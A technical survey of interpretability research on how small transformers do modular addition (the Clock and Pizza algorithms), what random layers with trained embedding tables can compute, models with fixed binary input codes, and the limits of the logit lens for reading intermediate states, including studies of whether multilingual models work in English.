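Adding more circles of this kind doesn't help on a 12-hour dial. Odd frequencies also put 1 and 7 opposite each other, and even frequencies give 2 and 8 the same output vector. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another, so other circles can make up for the one that works poorly for that pair.

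### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. A network that uses only the sum of the two vectors responds identically to a change in either, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1. In an exact Clock, the cosine for one circle is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%. By this measure, the second network is clearly not a Pizza, but its score is too high for an exact Clock.

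The second measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies across all pairs. An exact Pizza scores 0, because a − b alone determines the correct logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. An exact Clock has no score, because its correct logit never varies and the ratio is zero divided by zero. A high score therefore shows that the variation has some cause other than a − b, but it doesn't establish that the network multiplies.

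In a third test, Zhong and colleagues replaced the input table, W_E, with a version that kept only one circle and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula can score this high even if the network does not use the Clock algorithm, because the formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that each explains 81% of the variance in logits that follow the other exactly. It therefore applies a stricter test to its own networks, which add modulo 31, by measuring how much variance the Pizza formula explains beyond what the Clock formula does. The gain was at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits.

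With only one circle kept, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

The design of the network influences the algorithm but doesn't determine it. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. After several tries, they found a very wide network with ordinary attention that met their criteria for a Pizza.

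### Circles with little visible effect

The embeddings of the constant-attention network contained three more circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the angle of one of the main circles. If we average the vectors for a and b on such a circle, we get

cos(w(a−b)) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))

This already points along the full angle of the sum, so it needs no further doubling. With a minus sign, it contributes −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit of c. For an opposite pair, where the main circle fails, w(a−b) is 180°, so the contribution favors the correct answer. On the dial, doubling the angle moves both 1 and 7 to 2, and the minus sign moves the result to the opposite position, 8, which is the sum of 1 and 7.

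The accompanying circles are easy to see in W_E, but removing them lowered the trained network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Keeping only these circles lowered it to 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they form early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, and that weight decay later makes them less important. In another network, removing a similar circle after 600 training passes lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

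Accuracy can hide a larger effect on the logits, however. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained constant-attention networks on the same task and found that the full logits of their main example fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. (R² is the share of variance that a formula explains.) Most neurons responded mainly to one frequency and more weakly to twice that frequency, and the weaker response contributed the same correction for opposite pairs. The Pizza factor can be written as

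|cos(x/2)| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos x − 0.08 cos 2x + …, with x = w(a−b)

If the correction subtracts 0.42 cos x, the factor varies only between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. The result is close to a Clock, although the network adds its input vectors first. Distance irrelevance might not reflect this change, because it is a ratio and stays near 0 as long as the remaining variation depends on a − b.

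Yip and colleagues also explained how the feed-forward layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly at some angle φ, and its output weights peak at 2φ. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

In the main example, the sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues could bound the error from the weights without running the network on every pair, but the guaranteed bounds were much looser, at 48–70%. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched, so the explanation doesn't apply equally well to all of them.

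### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

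Placing numbers on a circle can group them approximately even when the modulus is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. In a network that adds modulo 67, a neuron with frequency 11 responds to numbers a few steps of 6 apart, such as 61, 0, 6 and 12, which are neighbours on the circle for that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a few groups, and several frequencies together leave only the correct answer. By one version of their estimate, about log p randomly chosen frequencies give an even chance of a reasonable margin between the correct answer and the others, where p is the modulus. For p = 113 that is 4.7, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

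In transformers and in networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus p, for moduli up to the thousands. Before the ReLU, first-layer neurons were close to a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency, and in many training settings McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing any accuracy. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input table learned about p/2 frequencies, while adding the table or another layer reduced this to a handful. The researchers don't know why. Even a transformer whose layers stay random can learn modular addition by adjusting its tables.

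*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines groups of neurons with the same frequency in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. Adding two vectors on a circle produces a disc, whereas multiplying them, as the Clock algorithm does, would produce a circle. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. By contrast, networks that received the two input vectors side by side instead of added together had a four-dimensional, doughnut-shaped arrangement.

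They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. They compared the distributions of these pairs using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The networks with ordinary and constant attention were 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17–0.20 from the networks that received the vectors side by side. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice.

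This conclusion goes further than the results. Their theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which rules out multiplication, so the case against the Clock depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks. They report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends on the sum a + b, and they describe attention as a weak source of nonlinearity. They also calculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measures for every possible question. Neither measure always separated the two designs. They describe the designs as very close on all measures, but the difference in gradient symmetricity was large, at 0.78 on the same scale.

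How similar the networks are depends on the level at which one describes them:

| Level of description | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output vectors | circles | circles |
| Input to the feed-forward layer | mostly a sum of vectors, with a product-like term in some neurons | a sum of vectors |
| Gradient symmetricity in Zhong and colleagues' examples | 33% | 99% |
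| Errors with only one circle | don't depend on a − b | concentrated at certain values of a − b |
| Whole network | several frequencies narrow down the answer | several frequencies narrow down the answer |

McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm by the last row, while Zhong and colleagues define it by the rows in between. The evidence for a shared strategy is good, and the distinction between adding and multiplying networks looks less sharp than it did in 2023. But predicting which answers will go wrong when a circle is missing requires the finer description, which neither table provides.

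### Other group operations

A similar dispute concerns group multiplication, which covers any operation with rules like those of modular addition. One example is combining two shuffles of a list into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, generalized the Clock to this setting by proposing that the network represents each group element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of a circle.

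According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. A coset is a set of related group elements, such as all the shuffles that move the first item to third place. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first item to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without any matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues proposed a more unified account in 2024.

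McCracken and colleagues see the coset mechanism as support for their account, because approximate cosets include exact ones. But they tested only modular addition, and conjecture that the account extends to all groups. They also object to reading matrices directly from the embeddings, as Chughtai and colleagues did. With small training batches, about 5% of the larger entries in their embedding tables lay outside the range −1 to 1, and some exceeded 2, which no entry of a rotation matrix can do. They suggest that the table instead contains scaled projections of such matrices. The same table can therefore fit more than one account of how the network combines its inputs.

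### Numbers in pretrained models

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers periodically, but non-modular addition requires the size of the answer as well as its remainder. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that pretrained models use slow waves mainly to estimate the size and fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Giving such a model pretrained token embeddings restored its performance, which is direct evidence that the periodic input table helps.

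In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described several language models as representing numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. Their interventions showed that the helix affects the models' answers to addition problems. They proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock, though another algorithm could also use circles that affect the answers.

More recent work suggests that a model may not calculate with a circle even when the circle has an obvious purpose. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism is built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which matches the 12 months or 7 weekdays. For "three months after October", it would add 10 and 3 as ordinary numbers rather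 than move around a circle of months. The model would then have to convert 13 into January.

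## Training only the tables, or everything except the input table

In ordinary training, the tables and the layers adapt to each other, so it is hard to tell which holds what the model has learned. Two experiments separate their contributions. One trains only the tables and keeps the layers at their random starting weights, while the other trains everything except the input table.

### Trained tables around random layers

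In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) asked whether training has to build the circuits that researchers find in transformers, or whether random weights can already perform the same computations. They froze all the layers of a randomly initialized GPT-2-type transformer and trained only the token vectors, the position vectors and a separate output table. In the model for adding ten-digit numbers, about 104,000 parameters were trainable and 25 million were frozen.

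There were four tasks. In modular addition, the model added two numbers modulo 199. In needle in a haystack, it read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, followed by one of the markers, and had to give that marker's value. It also had to add ten-digit numbers digit by digit, and to decide whether a string of parentheses balances. All the models had two layers, and the figures are median accuracies over ten runs:

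| Task | Random layers, both tables trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, only output table trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, only input vectors trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% | 100% |
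| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

At width 1,024, a fully trained transformer did no better on any of the tasks than one with random layers. But random layers need much more width than trained ones, most obviously for modular addition.

The parentheses task is a weak test of what random layers can do. Zhong and Andreas also tried a transformer whose attention only adds up everything that came before, and it scored 97% on parentheses. It scored only 18% on needle in a haystack and 26% on ten-digit addition, about the same as random layers with only the output table trained. Training the input vectors alone solved three of the four tasks, probably because input vectors can change what the layers compute, while an output table can only use what the layers have already computed.

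Modular addition required training both tables. When only one was trained, the model memorized roughly half to two-thirds of the training pairs but did no better than guessing on new pairs. Training the position vectors mattered as well. When they stayed random and both token tables were trained, accuracy on ten-digit addition was 48.5%.

The results look much like those of full training. The input vectors for modular addition formed circles. For needle in a haystack, a first-layer head linked each value to its marker, and a second-layer head linked the final marker to the right value, as an induction head would. Zhong and Andreas interpret the modular addition network as similar to a Clock because it scored 0.88 on both distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. However, the second score is closer to that of the earlier Pizza network.

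### How a table can steer a random head

A two-dimensional example shows how trained vectors can make use of a matrix that nobody trained. Suppose a frozen head has a W_QK with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the markers a and b have the input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the needle task, the marker at the end is a different token from the same marker in the list, so it has its own row of W_E. Multiplying a row (x, y) by this W_QK gives (−y, x). Training can therefore find these rows for the two final markers:

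| Final marker | Row of W_E | Row times W_QK | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The head now attends to the correct marker in both cases. But the final marker b has the same input vector as the listed marker a and is at right angles to the listed b, so someone who had only the input table would match the markers wrongly. If the frozen W_QK had been the identity matrix, the rows for the two final markers would have been (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the table would have suggested the right match. The same task can thus produce different geometry, depending on the frozen random matrix.

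The same trick works in a real first-layer head. A random W_Q maps a long vector to a much shorter one, so some input vector can almost always produce any query we want. The same is true of W_K and keys. But each row of W_E also has to suit the other heads and the feed-forward block, and a wide model has more dimensions for meeting all these requirements at once. In theory, even the tables can stay random. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make one random attention layer with random tables act as a kernel estimator, a standard statistical method that averages over examples.

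### Computation in a few directions

Zhong and Andreas propose that training the tables restricts the model's states to a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function, which they call subspace selection. In the modular addition network, ten directions explained 64% of the variance after the first layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable single coordinates explained only about 3%, so the computation is not in a small set of neurons.

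This measurement doesn't always separate the two kinds of network. On the needle-in-a-haystack task, ten directions explained 30% of the variance with random layers and 84% with trained ones. Zhong and Andreas got better evidence from a test in which one random transformer had to imitate another. When they trained only the imitator's tables, its error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. Fully trained imitators did much better. Random layers therefore seem limited to computations that need few directions at a time.

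Memorization needs more than trained tables. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained model of width 128 memorized 81% of these assignments, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter. With random layers, the model memorized 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. These figures suggest that tables are an inefficient place to store knowledge, though much of a model's knowledge could still sit in its input embeddings, as Zhong and Andreas write in their discussion.

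Models with random layers were also weak at language modeling. On TinyStories, a model with random layers of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 with about 10 million trainable parameters. A fully trained model of width 32 reached about the same loss with 0.7 million, and the best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense. Using four random layers instead of two made the loss worse.

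Adding random layers also lowers accuracy in arithmetic. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, repeated the ten-digit addition task and got 100% accuracy with two random layers, 24% with eight and 23% with sixteen. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which each random layer makes the states of different tokens more alike. They propose that rank collapse also explains subspace selection. This is plausible for deep networks, but they found little rank collapse in two-layer networks, where most of the successes were.

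Trained layers are also more useful than random ones for tasks they weren't trained on. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that a model learned copying and addition better with six frozen layers from the pretrained Gemma 4 31B than with six frozen random layers of the same width.

### What inspecting the weights would miss

Training changed only the tables in Zhong and Andreas's models, yet the algorithm runs in the random layers. Zhong and Andreas warn that if random models can carry out structured algorithms, interpretability research that inspects parameter matrices without looking at how the model behaves on natural data may be fundamentally limited.

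The layers' random weights were set before anyone introduced a task, so they cannot reveal whether the model adds numbers or checks parentheses. The tables alone are not much more reliable, since in the two-dimensional example they suggest the wrong match.

But the warning is less convincing for products of weights. In that example, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ gives the correct scores because it combines the learned vectors with the matrix they adapted to, so an analyst could find the match without running the model. The two-layer mechanism in the full needle task would need the longer product used for induction heads.

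### A 16-bit code instead of an input table

Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, did the reverse, replacing the input table with a fixed code and training everything else. The tokenizer has 49,152 tokens, and each token already has a number. Fifteen binary digits can distinguish only 32,768 tokens, so the code uses sixteen. Digit j of token t is

c_j(t) = ⌊t / 2^j⌋ mod 2, for j = 0, 1, …, 15

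For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so the code for token 5 is (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 0), starting with the digit for 2⁰. The model has a width of 2,048, so Bochkov repeats each code 128 times to fill the vector. Repetition adds no information, and all the input vectors lie in a 16-dimensional subspace.

The geometry of these vectors comes from how the tokens are numbered, not from training. Tokens 5 and 7 have a cosine of 0.82 because their binary codes have two 1s in the same positions, and tokens 5 and 8 have a cosine of 0 because theirs have none. "Dog" could easily be closer to a punctuation mark than to "dogs". Tokenizers often give lower numbers to more common tokens, so the code may contain some information about frequency.

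Bochkov trained five models from random weights on 100 billion prediction targets each. The first had an ordinary learned input table and 1.81 billion parameters, and the second had the plain code and 1.71 billion. The third used a recoded version in which different tokens share digits. The fourth had an extra layer, which restored about two-thirds of the parameters lost by removing the input table. The fifth rescaled the codes. A plain code with eight ones has a length of 32 after repetition, while a row in the learned table starts with a length of about 0.9. Normalization corrects the scale of each block's input, but the long vector remains in the residual stream, and anything a block adds is small by comparison.

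All five models had a separate, trainable output table. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a passage out of four, PIQA asks which of two answers makes physical sense, and LAMBADA asks for a missing last word:

| Input | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.8% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| Plain code | 52.4% | 70.5% | 42.8% |
| Recoded | 51.4% | 71.2% | 42.3% |
| Plain code, extra layer | 52.9% | 70.5% | 42.9% |
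| Rescaled code | 53.3% | 71.5% | 44.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | – |

Every model with a fixed code learned a good deal of language, so a model can predict words and choose sensible endings at this level without input vectors that reflect meaning.

The learned table still did better than the best fixed code, by 4.5 points on HellaSwag, 1.2 on PIQA and 3.2 on LAMBADA. After 48 billion targets, the model with a learned table scored 54.2%, 71.6% and 43.4% on these tests, about the same as the rescaled code after 100 billion. Using a fixed code therefore lowered scores about as much as halving the training. The true effect may be larger, because the learning rate was still well above its final value at the earlier checkpoint, and models usually improve as it comes down. The gap on LAMBADA also grew from 1.5 to 3.2 points between the two checkpoints, so there's no sign that longer training would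 close it.

Bochkov trained each of these models only once, so the small differences between the four fixed codes mean little. All four scored below the learned table on all three tests, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, every model, including the one with a learned table, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test can't show whether the fixed codes lost any knowledge.

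A smaller study, Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), trained each version three times, with about half a billion parameters and 16–17 billion training tokens. The average perplexity was 2.36 with the plain code and 2.44 with a learned table. Runs of the same version differed by almost 5%, so this gap doesn't show that either version is better. Perhaps a learned table becomes useful only in larger models or with more training, but the two studies also used different data and tokenizers.

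### Identifying a token and representing its meaning

A row in an ordinary input table distinguishes its token from every other token, and it can also be similar to the rows of related tokens. The binary code only distinguishes tokens, so the layers have to make the representations of related tokens similar.

Leaving out normalization, a weight matrix W in the first layer that reads a code vector x computes

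x W = Σ_j c_j b_j

where b_j is the sum of the 128 rows of W that read digit j. Every token's query, key or neuron input is thus a sum of at most 16 vectors that all tokens share, so training can't adjust one token without affecting others. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward block can then respond to particular combinations of digits. This lets the model treat "dog" and "dogs" alike even when their codes have little in common. In a model of this kind, the effective embeddings would be a better place to look for meaning than the input vectors.

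The output table could also hold some of the meaning. In Bochkov's large models, this table had about 100 million trainable parameters, and He and colleagues found that the output vectors of ordinary models reflect word categories. The fixed-code results therefore show only that the model can do without learned token vectors at the input; it may still need them at the output. Bochkov makes the same point about the smaller study.

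Earlier experiments with a different fixed input led to bolder claims. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), Bochkov drew each token's characters as a 32 by 32 pixel image, compressed the image into a vector and froze the vector. These vectors clustered by token length, not meaning. Yet models that used them, with up to half a billion parameters and about 9 billion training tokens, had almost the same loss curves as models with learned tables.

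Bochkov also reported that a model with a frozen input table scored 22.3% on MMLU, while its counterpart with a learned table scored 11.4%. Bochkov attributed the gap to interference, on the theory that a learned table has to represent both what a token looks like and what it means. But guessing would give 25%, so neither score is evidence of knowledge, and the difference may come from how the models format their answers. The interference argument does not appear in the 2026 papers.

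The shapes of the characters probably don't matter much. Bochkov's *Growing Transformers* (2025) compared nine-layer models, with one run each, and reported a final training perplexity of 3.71 with the visual vectors, 3.72 with 16-bit codes and 3.77 with a learned table. However, when Bochkov replaced the characters with images of random noise, training still worked but was 5 to 10 times slower. The slowdown suggests that inputs affect training in some way beyond telling tokens apart.

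So some property of the fixed vectors affects how easily a model can use them, but no one has isolated it. Bochkov suggests comparing the codes with fixed random vectors and with a learned table with only 16 numbers per token. The second comparison would help show whether the remaining gap comes from freezing the input table or from giving it so few dimensions.

### When the tables and layers learn together

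The two experiments show that a table can select a computation it doesn't contain, and that a model can learn language from input vectors that carry no learned meaning. Neither result establishes how an ordinary model works, because ordinary training changes both the tables and the layers. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually develops the mechanisms they found or builds different ones.

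An ordinary model may also depend on a table that another model could do without. For example, Zhou and colleagues restored a model's accuracy on addition by giving it pretrained number embeddings. One model's ability to learn from binary codes does not show that an ordinary model would still work if its input vectors were replaced after training.

Dong and colleagues tested an intermediate case by freezing only the query and key matrices in every layer at their random initial values. The model still formed induction heads, and it found the right value in 97% of retrieval tests, compared with 100% for a fully trained model. Its loss on Wikipedia text was 3.07, compared with 2.78 with full training. When they fixed the attention pattern so that it could no longer depend on the tokens, retrieval accuracy fell to 11%. The rest of the model had evidently learned to produce states that a random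 W_QK could use, much as the trained tables did in Zhong and Andreas's experiments. Full training also adjusts W_QK to fit the states, and we can't tell from the finished weights how much of the fit came from changes to W_QK and how much from changes to the states.

The same study gives a better idea of where a model stores memorized facts when training isn't limited to the tables. With everything trainable, a small model memorized all of the random associations in Zhong and Andreas's task. It memorized 69% with frozen queries and keys, but only 19% with frozen feed-forward blocks, even though its tables were still trainable.

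## Reading intermediate states with the output table

A trained model's weights are the same for every text, so they don't show how the model arrives at a particular prediction. To find out, researchers run the model and read the residual stream between layers, most often with the logit lens.

### The logit lens

Write h_ℓ for the state after layer ℓ, F_k for what layer k adds, and L for the number of layers. The model's logits are

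norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L) W_U

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add:

lens(h_ℓ) = norm(h_ℓ) W_U

After the last layer, these scores are the model's real logits.

The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post about GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right kind, and the final top token usually ranked high by the middle of the network. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "175", it showed "million" and then a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The comma was the model's final prediction, so the lens had converged on the model's output rather than the right answer.

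Reading intermediate states with the output table is plausible for two reasons. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the existing coordinates stay in place unless a layer learns to change them. Weight decay also penalizes one large change more than many small ones. If a change of size c has a penalty of c², spreading it evenly over n layers reduces the total penalty to n(c/n)² = c²/n.

nostalgebraist therefore expected states to resemble the input token at first and the output later, with a gradual transition. Before the first layer, the lens does show the input token, because GPT-2's tables are tied. But after a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. This fits the large effect of GPT-2's first feed-forward block.

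Readers pointed out that this comparison exaggerated the change, so nostalgebraist also tracked the input token's rank. It often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, far above the middle of the list. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the rare word "plasma" stayed unusually high at its first occurrence. Where the model had to repeat the word, the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. The information needed to copy the word was available at another position long before the word appeared as a prediction.

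### A French word on its way to Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) to translate. The correct next token is 花. At the last position, the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model ranked the English word "flower" first, and the final layer ranked 花 first.

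For the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, they report averages over many translation prompts of this kind:

| Layers | Word with most probability | Entropy | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | neither version of the word | about 14 bits | about 20% |
| 41–70 | English version | 1–2 bits | about 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese version | low | rises to 30% |

Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, so equal probabilities would give an entropy of about 15 bits, and the first half of the network comes close to that. Token energy measures how near a state h is to the output vectors:

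E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t / average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs s, t

A state as close to the output vectors as they are to each other would score 100%. The low values mean that most of each state points in directions that have little effect on W_U's output, even in layers where the lens gives a confident prediction. A small overlap is enough for high confidence because a normalized state in this model has a length of about 90 and an output vector about 1.5, so a cosine of 0.1 gives a logit of about 14.

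### What the lens assumes

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate state uses the same directions for the same tokens as the final state. For the lens to work on a layer 20 state that represents "York" as the next word, the state must represent it along York's column of W_U, and nothing else in the state may change the ranking. Training doesn't enforce this, because the model multiplies only the final state by W_U.

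The three-token example shows what happens when the assumption fails. The columns of W_U are (−1, 0) for "new", (1, −1) for "York" and (1, 1) for "shoes". Suppose the last layer reverses the sign of the second coordinate by adding (0, −2y) to every state (x, y). To predict "York", the model needs a final state of (1, −1), so the state before that layer must be (1, 1):

| State | new | York | shoes | Top token |
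|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer, (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 | shoes, 84% |
| After the last layer, (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | York, 84% |

The earlier state contains everything needed to predict "York", but the lens confidently outputs "shoes". It would output "York" whenever the model is about to predict "shoes". This problem arises when layers use different coordinates from one another. A change of basis applied to the whole model would not change the lens's output, because the matrices cancel.

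### Where the lens fails

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented failures of the logit lens in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21. A variant that also runs the state through the model's last layer helped only partly. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

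The probabilities can be badly skewed even when the top token looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both for the lens and for the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's averages differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise from layer to layer only because the lens becomes less biased against it, even if the layers have added no evidence for it.

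These failures have several causes, and more than one can affect the same model:

- **Changed coordinates.** In Pythia 12B, the pattern in which the states' coordinates vary together changes steadily with depth, and often sharply at the last layer. This is the problem in the example above.
- **Common offsets.** Later layers may add roughly the same vector in every context, and the model can come to rely on it. The lens replaces that vector with zero. A shared vector that is already in the stream, such as the one in GPT-Neo's token vectors, can also favor the same tokens everywhere until a later layer removes it.
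- **Outlier dimensions.** Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two coordinates that vary far more than the rest. If W_U gives them any weight, they can dominate an intermediate reading.
- **Normalization.** A large coordinate that W_U ignores still flattens the probabilities through the final normalization, as with entropy neurons. If later layers remove such a coordinate, the lens will have understated the model's confidence.
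- **Other information.** A state also holds material for attention heads at later positions and for calculations that are still under way. Wendler and colleagues point out that the lens either hides this information or turns it into noise.

Researchers can reduce the first two problems by fitting a matrix and an offset for each layer, as the tuned lens does. Even with such a correction, a list of tokens cannot fully describe a state that contains more than a prediction.

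### Do tied weights explain the success in GPT-2?

A common explanation for why the lens works in GPT-2 is that its tables are tied, so states begin and end in the same coordinates. Other models don't fit this explanation:

| Model | Tables | Logit lens readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | sensible guesses from early layers on |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | tied | nothing plausible before layer 21 |
| BLOOM 560M, OPT-125M | tied | often the input token, in more than half the layers |
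| Llama-2 70B | untied | correct meaning from about the middle |
| Llama-3.1 70B | untied | mostly readable from the middle on |

Tying is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The contrast also appears within one model family. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) decoded GPT-2 medium's intermediate states on questions about capital cities and found distinct stages: the country appeared first, then its capital, and then the top prediction stopped changing. It reports signs of the same stages in GPT-J, which is untied, and in the 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM.

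Tying does explain the reading at the very start, which is the direct path and so tends to favor the input token. If the layers leave much of the input vector in place, the input token can stay the top-ranked token, as it does in BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M. Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied table takes on the geometry of an output table, so tying may well put the first state into output coordinates. But tying doesn't directly constrain the coordinates the intermediate layers use.

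### Does Llama-2 work in English?

When a model translates the French "fleur" into the Chinese 花, reading its intermediate states with the output table gives an English word before the Chinese one. Researchers disagree about what this shows about how multilingual models work internally. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training data and Chinese 0.13%, so one might expect the model to translate into English, work in English, and translate back.

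Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that a decoded token would identify a language. They recorded the probability of both versions at each layer while the model translated a word, repeated it, or filled a gap in a sentence. In the middle layers of all three sizes of Llama-2, the English version was more probable on the translation and gap-filling tasks. When the model repeated a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together. With French, German and Russian, English rose first even on the repetition task. Many words in these languages take several tokens, which may make this effect more pronounced.

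Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama-2 translates into English. They propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts happen to lie closer to English output vectors because the model saw so much English. A small example shows that the lens can't distinguish the two accounts. Let the first coordinate stand for the concept of a flower and the second for the output language, with positive values for Chinese. Give "flower" the output vector (1, −0.2) and 花 the vector (0.7, 1), and leave out normalization:

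| State | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only, (10, 0) | 10 | 7 | flower, 95% |
| Concept and Chinese, (10, 5) | 9 | 12 | 花, 95% |

The first state contains nothing about language. "Flower" wins only because its vector has a larger share of the concept.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* for the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space centered on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded states. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which had the least. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B they rarely appeared for function words such as prepositions.

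Schut and colleagues also added steering vectors to make a model write about a topic. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the output language. This counts against a perfectly language-neutral concept space, but we would expect the same result if the concepts were shared but lay nearer to English, or if the models' better English made the English vectors more accurate.

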